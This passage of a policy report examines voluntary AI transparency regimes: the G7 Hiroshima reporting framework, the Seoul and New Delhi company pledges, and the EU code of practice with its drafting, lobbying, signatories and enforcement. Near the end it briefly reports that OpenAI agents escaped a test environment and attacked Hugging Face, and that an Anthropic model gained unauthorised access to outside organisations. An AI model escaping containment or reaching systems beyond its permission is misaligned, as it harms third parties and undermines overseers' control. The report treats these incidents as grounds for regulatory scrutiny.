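OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) shows how much freedom the form allows. One question is whether an organisation provides information about the sources of its training data, "as appropriate". OpenAI answers in two sentences that its system cards contain general information about these sources, which it discloses "at a high level" because of "trade secret sensitivities". The answer doesn't name any sources or explain how much detail "a high level" includes.

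Bogen and colleagues report that TELUS Digital, a Canadian technology services company, marked multiple sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. The framework lets OpenAI decide how much detail its trade secrets allow and TELUS Digital decide which questions apply to its business. A reader cannot use the two reports to judge which company is more open, because OpenAI is withholding information and TELUS Digital says it has none to give.

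OpenAI was much more specific about red-teaming. Before launching GPT-4o, it worked with more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. It linked to the model's system card for more detail. It named a few types of metrics, such as how often a system flags a model's outputs, but gave no figures. It said that an independent auditor reviews its security at least once a year, but didn't name the auditor or report any findings.

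The code recommends a report for every significant new release. OpenAI's answer on this point is also narrower than the code, saying that it "typically" publishes a system card for significant releases that advance the frontier or bring new kinds of risk. A company can therefore use wording close to the code's to describe a practice that covers fewer models, and the process does not require it to explain the difference.

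Bogen and colleagues see this kind of answer as part of a wider pattern in which some of the largest developers relied heavily on documents they had already published, and the companies with the most capacity to give detail sometimes gave less. Linking to a system card avoids duplication and can lead readers to much better evidence, but it makes reports harder to compare, and the company may later change or delete the page.

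### Benefits without verification

The framework's best-supported benefit is to the reporting companies themselves. Participants told the OECD that preparing a report clarified roles and improved communication among technical, legal and executive teams. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also highlights these benefits. They are plausible, since no single department could answer all 39 questions. Participants volunteered and had some reason to praise the exercise, but a company can find a gap in its own procedures even if no outsider checks its report.

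A HAIP report covers how a whole organisation handles risk, which a model report does not. A business choosing an AI supplier can learn who oversees safety at the supplier and how incidents are handled, then ask for more detail before signing a contract. Researchers can look for common practices across countries and industries.

The framework has had mixed success in attracting wide participation. By January 2026, 57 countries and one region had joined a group of governments supporting the Hiroshima process, but only 24 organisations had filed reports by November 2025. About half the respondents to the survey by Bogen and colleagues knew of the framework but did not know it in detail. The form's flexibility made it easier for very different organisations to take part but made their reports harder to compare. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described practices across the whole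 company, ten combined these with information about particular models, and one concentrated on models.

The OECD accepts that comparability is sometimes limited. Participants nevertheless objected strongly to ranking the reports, arguing that it could penalise honesty and deter others from joining. The objection has some merit in a voluntary scheme, where a company that admits a weakness may look worse than one that leaves it out. But without reliable comparisons, careful companies get little public credit. Bogen and colleagues point out that companies may also resist comparison because it would expose their gaps.

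Verification would partly address the worry about honesty, because readers could then tell a candid report from a flattering one. Bogen and colleagues propose that each report state which parts an independent auditor has reviewed, who did the review, when, and what they found. This modest step wouldn't require any new audits, but it would separate checked claims from unchecked ones. OpenAI's answer about its security audits does this only in part.

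The result is much closer to the reported American position of 2023 than to the European one. The EU had wanted someone to check compliance and name companies that broke the code. The OECD names the organisations that submit reports and leaves readers to notice which ones are missing.

### The 2026 revision

The OECD announced in March 2026 that it was streamlining the framework and invited organisations to test a new version, according to its *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*. Version 2.0 has since opened. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, it is open to a wider range of organisations, including those that deploy or supply advanced AI systems as well as those that develop them.

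This could produce more useful information for businesses that buy AI, because the company that adapts a model often knows more about its use than the original developer does. It could also make comparison harder unless each type of organisation gets its own questions, as participants in the first round requested. The OECD's description of the new version mentions a standardised structure but no outside check on the answers. Organisations can submit reports at any time, and the OECD will use those that arrived by 1 September 2026 in its next review.

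## Company pledges at the AI summits in Seoul and New Delhi

While the G7 governments were turning their code into a questionnaire, companies made pledges at a separate series of international AI summits. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The pledge specified a document and a deadline, so anyone could check whether a company had delivered, which was much harder with the White House commitments and the G7 code. In New Delhi in February 2026, companies promised data about how people use AI.

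### The request before Bletchley

Before hosting the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the UK encouraged frontier AI developers to publish their safety policies. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* explains that publication would show how companies were carrying out their voluntary commitments, help them share safety practices and increase public trust.

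The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* lists six companies that published policies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six had signed the White House commitments that July, Google DeepMind through its parent company. The request therefore drew more detail from companies that had already made promises but brought in no new companies. The government also published safety processes for companies to consult, adding that these were not government policy "that must be enacted".

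### What the companies signed in Seoul

The UK and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. The UK government called the agreement a world first because it included companies from the United States, China and the Middle East. Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia and 01.AI joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit, as the date of the last additions.

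AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the original text, has eight numbered paragraphs. In the first five, companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models, set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how they will stay below those thresholds, and say what they will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, they promise not to develop or deploy the model. Paragraph VI covers responsibilities inside the company, and paragraphs VII and VIII cover transparency.

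The Seoul preamble condenses the eight White House commitments into one long sentence, which the companies "affirm". This extended the commitments to firms that had never signed in Washington, such as Mistral, Naver, Samsung and Zhipu, but some detail was lost. White House signatories had promised a report for each significant release, covering safety tests as well as capabilities. The Seoul sentence mentions public reports on capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses, but doesn't connect them to any release, so a company could launch a model without a report and still argue that it had kept this promise.

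The preamble also lets companies change their approach over time, as long as they announce the change publicly and give their reasons.

### Who decides what is disproportionate

Paragraph VII is the main disclosure clause. Companies "will" provide public transparency about how they carry out the first six paragraphs. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit".

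It is unclear whether the proportionality test applies to both exceptions. Suppose a company could publish a summary of its biological tests that would help researchers a great deal and attackers very slightly. If the test covers only commercial information, the company can withhold the summary because any increase in risk is enough. If the test covers both exceptions, the company should publish the summary.

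For commercial information, at least, the Seoul clause improves on the G7 code. Under the Seoul wording, a company that invokes trade secrets is supposed to weigh them against the public's interest in knowing, whereas the G7 code simply calls for companies to safeguard intellectual property when they share information. The Seoul clause is still weaker than the White House commitment on public reporting, which has no commercial exception.

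The text doesn't name anyone to do the weighing, so each company judges its own case, and it doesn't have to publish its reasoning. That probably tilts the outcome toward withholding, because the company bears the commercial cost of disclosure while most of the benefit goes to others. The words "except insofar as" allow a company to withhold only the part that would do harm, so it should still publish the rest, though outsiders can't tell whether it has withheld too much. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* described the transparency commitment as limited because companies wouldn't have to provide "any information" where an exception applied, which slightly overstates the exception.

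Under the same clause, when companies can't publish more detailed information, they "should still share" it with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". This is a sensible way to handle dangerous test results, but the commitment is less firm than the promise of public transparency because "should" replaces "will" and "as appropriate" lets the company decide when to share.

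The "trusted actors" that may receive information under the pledge include a company's home government, which the text defines as that of the country where the company has its headquarters. For nine of the original 16 signatories, that is the United States. The UK helped to secure the pledge but is the home government of none of them, so it has to qualify as a trusted actor in some other way.

Another gap is the timing of disclosure. Under paragraph I, companies assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Paragraph VII covers disclosure of how they implement paragraph I, but it gives no date by which anyone should receive the information. Officials have more time to prepare if they learn about a dangerous ability during training rather than on the day of release. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025)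 examines what these earlier assessments imply for disclosure.

Paragraph VIII commits companies to explaining how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models' risks, the adequacy of their safety frameworks and whether the companies follow those frameworks. A company could meet this commitment by saying that no outsiders take part, though that admission would still be useful to readers.

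None of the eight paragraphs creates a body to check compliance. In July 2025 a British MP asked what the government was doing to ensure the companies kept their promises. The minister, Feryal Clark, answered that the government expected signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that its AI Security Institute was discussing the frameworks with major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). She mentioned no penalty for a company that didn't publish.

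### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

The research organisation METR introduced the idea of frontier AI safety frameworks in 2023. In December 2025, its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 companies that had published one: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

The Paris summit deadline seems to have had an effect. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12. METR had already counted 12 in its March 2025 edition, so most of the increase came within weeks of the summit, and the total then stayed the same for the rest of the year. xAI had only a draft by the deadline and published its final framework in August.

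A company can also publish a framework without fulfilling the pledge. Several of the 12 documents METR compared lack elements that correspond closely to the Seoul text.

| Seoul paragraph | Element in METR's comparison | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| II: thresholds for intolerable risk | Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| III: measures to reduce risk | Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
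| IV: when to stop | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| IV: when to stop | Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |

A framework can lack an element without breaking the pledge, because the Seoul text allows companies to base thresholds on estimates of risk or on their safeguards instead of on what a model can do. Cohere's framework is the hardest to reconcile with the pledge because it lacks three of the four elements. It deals mainly with harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, whereas the signatories had promised frameworks "focused on severe risks". Cohere said it left out some of the more extreme risks because research on how likely they are is still immature.

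METR's count omits eight signatories. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that IBM summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six (01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) had published nothing that METR counted as a safety framework.

Newer evidence covers only some of these companies. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, graded nine developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026. It found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had still not published a framework more than two years after they signed in Seoul.

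The companies could claim that they have nothing to report if their models trail the leaders, because the pledge defines frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". But the signatories' promise to publish a framework didn't depend on having the best model, and Naver and G42 published theirs. Mistral has also signed the EU code of practice, which requires signatories to supply a framework to the AI Office, so the company may have given regulators a document that the public can't read.

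None of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu) appears on METR's list of companies with frameworks. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, never signed. The Future of Life Institute attributes the ratings of the Chinese companies it assessed largely to Chinese regulation rather than their own safety leadership, and it urges them to do more than follow government guidance. Of these companies, only Zhipu answered the institute's survey, and the institute considers it more transparent than its Chinese peers.

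### What the frameworks promise to reveal

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, examines the same 12 frameworks in much more detail. The researchers drew up 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the whole process. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). One or two researchers made the first assessment, and two others reviewed all 780 scores for consistency.

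The wording of a commitment affected its score. A company that "will" do something earned more than one that "may consider" it.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores are very low partly because the researchers chose an aspirational standard, based on industries that have managed dangerous technology for decades. A fairer benchmark may be a framework that combines the best provision any company already has on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median.

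Scores for transparency about evaluation results ranged from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored highest because it promised summaries to the public and its staff, and disclosures to its board and the government. OpenAI and Microsoft each scored 64%, though OpenAI didn't commit to alerting anyone if a model reached its highest danger level. Google DeepMind scored 43%. In its framework, the company "aims" to inform the authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses a material risk to public safety, but it doesn't commit to publishing the results.

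None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, so all scored 0% on that criterion. If a company announces that outsiders tested its model, readers therefore can't assume from its framework that the testers were free to publish an unwelcome finding. The scores don't show that any company has censored a report.

The study also scored companies on how well they specified what they would share with governments and other companies, which relates to the fallback in paragraph VII. Anthropic and G42 scored 90%. Anthropic, for example, promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection than its basic standard, and G42 promised more detailed information to the government of the United Arab Emirates. But seven of the 12 companies scored 25% or less, usually because their wording made sharing optional or because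 they described outsiders as giving advice rather than receiving information.

OpenAI scored 10%. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any external body about serious incidents or dangerous capabilities. Its testing agreement with the US AI Safety Institute suggests that it may share more than its written rules require.

Developers have another private channel through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute, the forum announced in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but didn't specify which companies had shared it or what kinds of incidents were involved. This private sharing fits the wording of the Seoul fallback quite well, but the public can learn little from it.

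Readers have several reasons to treat the study's scores with caution. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third overall. The researchers assessed only whether a framework contained a commitment, so a company could earn points for a danger threshold set far too high. Scores also depend on what an assessor counts. Meta came just ahead of Google DeepMind in this study, while rankings that include research and model reports put Google DeepMind well ahead.

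The biggest limitation is that a company's framework may not match what it does. As with the White House scores, a company may do more than it publishes, but it may also do less, as xAI did.

### A missing model report and unexplained changes

xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, even though its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. On paper its promises looked good. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives xAI 75% for its commitments to disclose risk assessments publicly, level with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI for the highest score on that criterion.

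xAI had some grounds for a defence, because its framework was still a draft when Grok 4 came out and the Seoul text sets no deadline for model reports. But the draft was what xAI had published to meet the Seoul deadline. If it was too provisional to govern a release in July, xAI had not really delivered a framework in February.

The final framework, which xAI published in August, was weaker than the draft. The draft had included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cybersecurity. xAI removed the thresholds from the final version, along with a commitment to have outside teams test its safeguards. It also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" with a statement that it "may" do so.

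Google DeepMind loosened parts of its framework in the same period. Its second version named three internal councils with a role in oversight, and its third replaced them with an "appropriate governance function", so readers could no longer tell who was responsible. The new version also allowed the company to consider competitors' models when judging whether an increase in risk was acceptable.

The researchers found no clear justification for these changes, although both companies had promised in the Seoul pledge to explain such updates. The changes may have been reasonable. A company may discover that its old threshold measured the wrong thing, or simplify its public document while tightening its internal rules. Without published reasons, outsiders can't distinguish such cases from a weakening of the company's commitments.

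Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026, when it removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally, but it published a long explanation of why. The explanation satisfied the Seoul promise to give reasons. The change itself is much harder to reconcile with paragraph IV, in which signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds, with no exception for a company whose competitors continue development.

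The Future of Life Institute concludes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. A serious argument for such conditions is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But a model is no less dangerous because a rival has released a similar one, and if every company measures itself against the others, they can all lower their standards together.

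California and other jurisdictions have since required some of these documents by law, but companies not covered by those laws still face no penalty for breaking the Seoul pledge.

### From dangerous capabilities to usage data

India announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at its AI Impact Summit on 19 February 2026. The Free Press Journal's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces 'New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments'* (2026) quotes the minister calling them voluntary commitments for "inclusive and shared AI". The participating companies included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* lists four Indian participants: BharatGen, Gnani.ai, Sarvam and Soket.

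Companies made two commitments, one on AI usage data and the other on linguistic diversity and cultural inclusion. Under the first, they agreed to analyse and publish "anonymized, aggregated insights" into how people use their systems, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Aggregated figures cover groups of users, so a company might report, for example, what share of its users in a country ask for help with programming or translation, without revealing any single conversation.

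India, the host, wanted this information for economic policy. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* quotes the ministry's aim to "generate evidence that supports policymaking" on jobs, skills, productivity and economic change. This is a strong reason for disclosure, because the companies hold records of what people ask their models to do, and a labour ministry can't easily collect this information itself. India also had a diplomatic aim. In Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*, the minister presents the initiative as building a "Global South-led perspective" on AI governance.

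The descriptions differ on how much the companies promised to tell the public. Fortune reports a promise to publish, while the ministry's phrase about generating evidence could also cover data that companies give only to officials. Companies keep flexibility in choosing their tools and evaluation methods, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. This makes it easier for a small Indian start-up and a large American developer to sign the same text, but it could also make their figures impossible to combine. If one company counts conversations and another counts users, a ministry can't add the results to estimate how many accountants in the country rely on AI.

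Usage figures are also hard to verify. Outsiders can test a model if they can get access to it, but they can't reconstruct a company's usage figures without its private records. A developer could choose categories that make its product look productive and leave out those that suggest it is replacing workers. Anonymisation protects users but removes much of the detail an independent researcher would need to check the results.

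The commitments don't deal with severe risks, although Fortune's heading for them is "A pair of safety commitments". DGA Group notes that AI safety was not a core theme of the summit, unlike at Bletchley. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a gradual shift in focus from the existential risks of frontier AI in 2023, through broader discussions in Seoul and Paris, to real-world impact in New Delhi. The change partly reflects what the host and many other countries needed to know. A government with millions of workers in occupations exposed to AI may have more immediate use for employment data than for a Californian company's threshold for biological risk.

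Companies probably find usage data easier to promise, since it reveals little about a model's dangers and may advertise its popularity. The New Delhi commitments left the Seoul ones in place but set no new deadline for Mistral, Zhipu and the other signatories without a safety framework to publish one.

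## The EU code of practice: who drafted it, who lobbied and who signed

Thirteen independent experts finished the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, as it was for the Seoul pledge, but developers that sign use the code to show that they are meeting their legal duties under the AI Act. Those duties apply whether or not they sign. Developers could still embarrass the EU by refusing, because a code that the leading developers ignored would have been of little use.

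### A voluntary way to meet binding duties

Article 53 of the Act covers every provider of a general-purpose AI model, which roughly means the company that develops the model and offers it in the EU. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider has to:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
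- tell companies that build products on the model enough to understand its capabilities and limitations;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Only the training summary has to be public. Trade secrets limit what a provider must tell its business customers, and the authorities have to keep the documentation they receive confidential. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare documentation for either group unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

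Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act links to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), these providers must notify the Commission, evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

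The code's three chapters turn these duties into more detailed commitments. The transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, and the safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55.

A provider can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance with the Act until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that companies are legally presumed to comply with the Act by following. Article 53 gives no such presumption for following the code, so in principle the Commission could still find a signatory that follows it in breach of the Act.

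The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes most of the practical differences between signing and not signing.

| Matter | Provider that signs | Provider that doesn't sign |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duties | Article 53, plus Article 55 for models with systemic risk | The same |
| Proof of compliance | Following the code | Other adequate means, which it must report and explain, for example by comparing its measures with the code's |
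| Supervision | The AI Office concentrates on whether it follows the code | It may get more requests for information and for access to its models |
| First year, to August 2026 | The AI Office promised to treat incomplete implementation as good faith | No equivalent promise |

Signing may also reduce a fine. The Commission must take commitments in codes of practice into account when it sets the amount, according to Springlex's copy of the legal text, *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

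A provider that signs only some chapters loses these benefits for the others. Signatories can withdraw at any time, and if the code changes, the AI Office will invite them to sign the new version. The AI Office plans to review the text at least every two years.

### How the drafting worked

The AI Office started the drafting process in July 2024 and appointed the thirteen experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They wrote three drafts before the final text and consulted on each. The European Commission counts more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops, while its July 2025 press release, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, mentions over 1,000 stakeholders. The participants included AI companies, academics, rightsholders, campaign groups and national governments.

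Some participants had more access than others. The most detailed account of this is *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report published in April 2025 by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which draws on interviews with participants and confidential lobbying papers. The chairs held separate workshops for companies that develop models. Fifteen American companies were on the reported list of invitations, nearly half of the total. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops and, according to sources, never received the minutes, despite a commitment to circulate them.

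Participants in the general meetings submitted questions beforehand through an online platform and voted on one another's. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants couldn't unmute themselves or post comments, but they could react with emojis. Deadlines were short, and people sometimes had to apply to speak about a document before they had seen it. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. According to a participant from the rights group Article 19, the organisers told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

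Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, denied that anyone had received "structural favouring". He said all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels, Kroet reported for Euronews in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. That may be true of the written consultations, but it's hard to reconcile with workshops that most participants couldn't attend.

There was a reasonable case for holding those workshops, because developers know which tests are feasible and were the ones being asked to sign. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement to Corporate Europe Observatory as a possible compromise, since the Act didn't require the AI Office to include civil society. Google complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers. Google was right about the numbers,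 but the separate workshops gave developers additional access.

The campaign groups also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process: Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank. Wavestone had a contract to help Microsoft introduce its Copilot assistant in French companies, and Intellera belonged to Accenture, which called itself a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CEPS's paying corporate members included all the big American technology companies. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the groups were taking a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies.

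Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings, collected questions and reviewed or summarised written submissions. Summarising gives a consultant some influence, because a busy chair may read only the summary, but Corporate Europe Observatory gives no example of a distorted summary. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom it consulted, said that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem.

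### Whether the drafts went beyond the law

The companies mainly argued that the drafts required more than the AI Act did. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and Google and Microsoft also complained in papers that the code went beyond the Act's scope. If the code is only a way of showing compliance, the companies had a point that it shouldn't require more than the law does.

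The dispute over outside evaluation shows why this was hard to settle. In the Commission's summary, Article 55 requires providers to "perform model evaluations" but doesn't mention outside evaluators. A participant from an AI governance group told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had resisted external evaluation during the drafting. In November 2026, however, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, described testing by outside experts as an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A company could reasonably answer that this obligation comes from the code rather than the Act. But the duty to evaluate a model is too vague to enforce unless someone defines a proper evaluation, and any definition will add detail that isn't in the statute.

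The Commission replied to the companies that the code neither creates new obligations nor extends existing ones. This is correct in the narrow sense that nobody has to sign. But the Commission also suggests that non-signatories compare their own measures with the code's, so a demanding code raises expectations even for companies that reject it. Even companies that might not sign therefore had good reason to fight over the text.

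Civil society groups and some legislators thought the drafts did too little. The second draft separated systemic risks, which providers had to assess, from additional risks that they could merely consider. In March 2025, after the third draft, eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen expressing "great concern" about leaving risks to fundamental rights largely to the companies' discretion. Rightsholders also objected to the procedures. In *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), the European Writers' Council called them flawed and said they favoured the AI industry.

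The US government also lobbied on the companies' side. Its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission, criticising the code as excessively burdensome and pushing for a pause in implementing the AI Act. The Commission confirmed receiving the letter in late April 2025. Vice President JD Vance had already warned at the Paris summit in February that European regulation could "kill" the technology, and the Trump administration had threatened tariffs on countries that taxed or fined American technology companies.

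### Did access change the text?

The evidence of unequal access is good, but the evidence that it changed the code is weaker. In the best example, Google and Microsoft sent national governments papers asking, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk. The third draft made that specific change, so lobbying is a plausible explanation.

Another explanation is that the drafters were convinced by the legal argument that the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, while much weaker models can also discriminate. But the definition, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, also covers negative effects on fundamental rights. The drafters could have kept discrimination on the mandatory list without contradicting the law, so the definition alone doesn't explain why they moved it.

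Even if lobbying led to the revision, it may not have done so through the workshops. Google and Microsoft sent these papers to national governments, which had representatives on the AI Board that would later help judge the code. Minutes of the workshops might show whether the companies made the same request there and how the chairs answered. Without minutes or a published reason for each change, outsiders can see only that a request came before a revision. The same problem affects the copyright chapter, where the third draft replaced several firm duties with promises of reasonable effort.

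The companies could also refuse to sign, which gave them influence that equal access wouldn't have removed. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company wouldn't sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. An anonymous civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures, and that the drafters therefore wanted to concede enough to get them. This is one participant's reading of the drafters' motives, but it fits their position. The Commission's push to reduce regulation to make European companies more competitive could have produced similar changes. Virkkunen had promised in February 2025 that the code would create no "extra burden".

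The timing of the reports suggests that the American letter arrived after the third draft came out in March. If so, it can't have influenced much of that draft, but both the letter and the earlier threats could have influenced the final text. The pause requested in the letter didn't happen in 2025, and the duties for model providers took effect on schedule that August.

Not every late change favoured the companies. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* quotes Brando Benifei, one of the legislators who led work on the Act, as saying that model providers had "obtained important concessions". He also said legislators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright in the final version. Corporate Europe Observatory published its report more than two months before the final version, so its account of a weakened code applies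 to the third draft.

### Who signed

The Commission asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025, the day before their legal duties began. A company that still disliked the text had one last chance to bargain, but by then it could only accept the code, reject it or sign only some of its chapters.

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). They included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Anthropic also signed. Google warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences.

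Meta refused to sign the code, as it had threatened. The Act still applies to Meta, so by refusing it gave up the simpler way of proving compliance and accepted that it might face closer questioning. A company that turned down the White House commitments or the Seoul pledge faced no comparable consequence.

xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said the Act and the code contained requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It must now show by other means that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright. Separate chapters thus let the EU gain a signature on severe risks from a company that might have rejected the whole code. They also let the company avoid commitments on documentation, which matter more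 to businesses that build on its models.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal shows that a large company could decline, but the accusation has some basis. The Commission had told companies that non-signatories might face more requests for information, and Bertuzzi reported that signatories expected smaller fines.

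By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories plus xAI. Meta was still missing, as were the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. Counting xAI, the list included nine of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul pledge. Some small firms had disappeared from it. Accexible, for example, was on the list in April 2026 but not in September, and the Commission's page does not explain why.

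Signatories have set up a taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help apply the code consistently. They can therefore still negotiate over any wording that remains vague, but without the campaign groups and rightsholders who took part in the drafting.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office couldn't enforce the duties for general-purpose models during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request documentation, evaluate models itself, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases the AI Office can restrict a model's availability in the EU. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

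The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which is probably wrong because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August.

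Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models after release, and Virkkunen confirmed that its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. These companies had to provide the summaries and explain how they complied with copyright law.

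The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mondaq describes requests to providers of general-purpose models as legally binding, and the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one or gives a misleading answer. For some other AI systems, the recipient of a simple request may choose not to reply. None of the voluntary codes discussed so far gives anyone a comparable power to demand information from a developer.

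The Commission didn't name the recipients at first. In October Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (*Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic*, 2026). That summer OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews article, says the AI Office acted because it was not satisfied with the documents the two companies had volunteered.

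These incidents also raised the question, highlighted in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), of whether the Act covers a model during testing. Some lawyers argue that the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules don't apply during testing, but said they do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, a developer could owe the AI Office information about a model it has never released if that model has caused trouble outside the laboratory. Companies may well challenge this interpretation in court.

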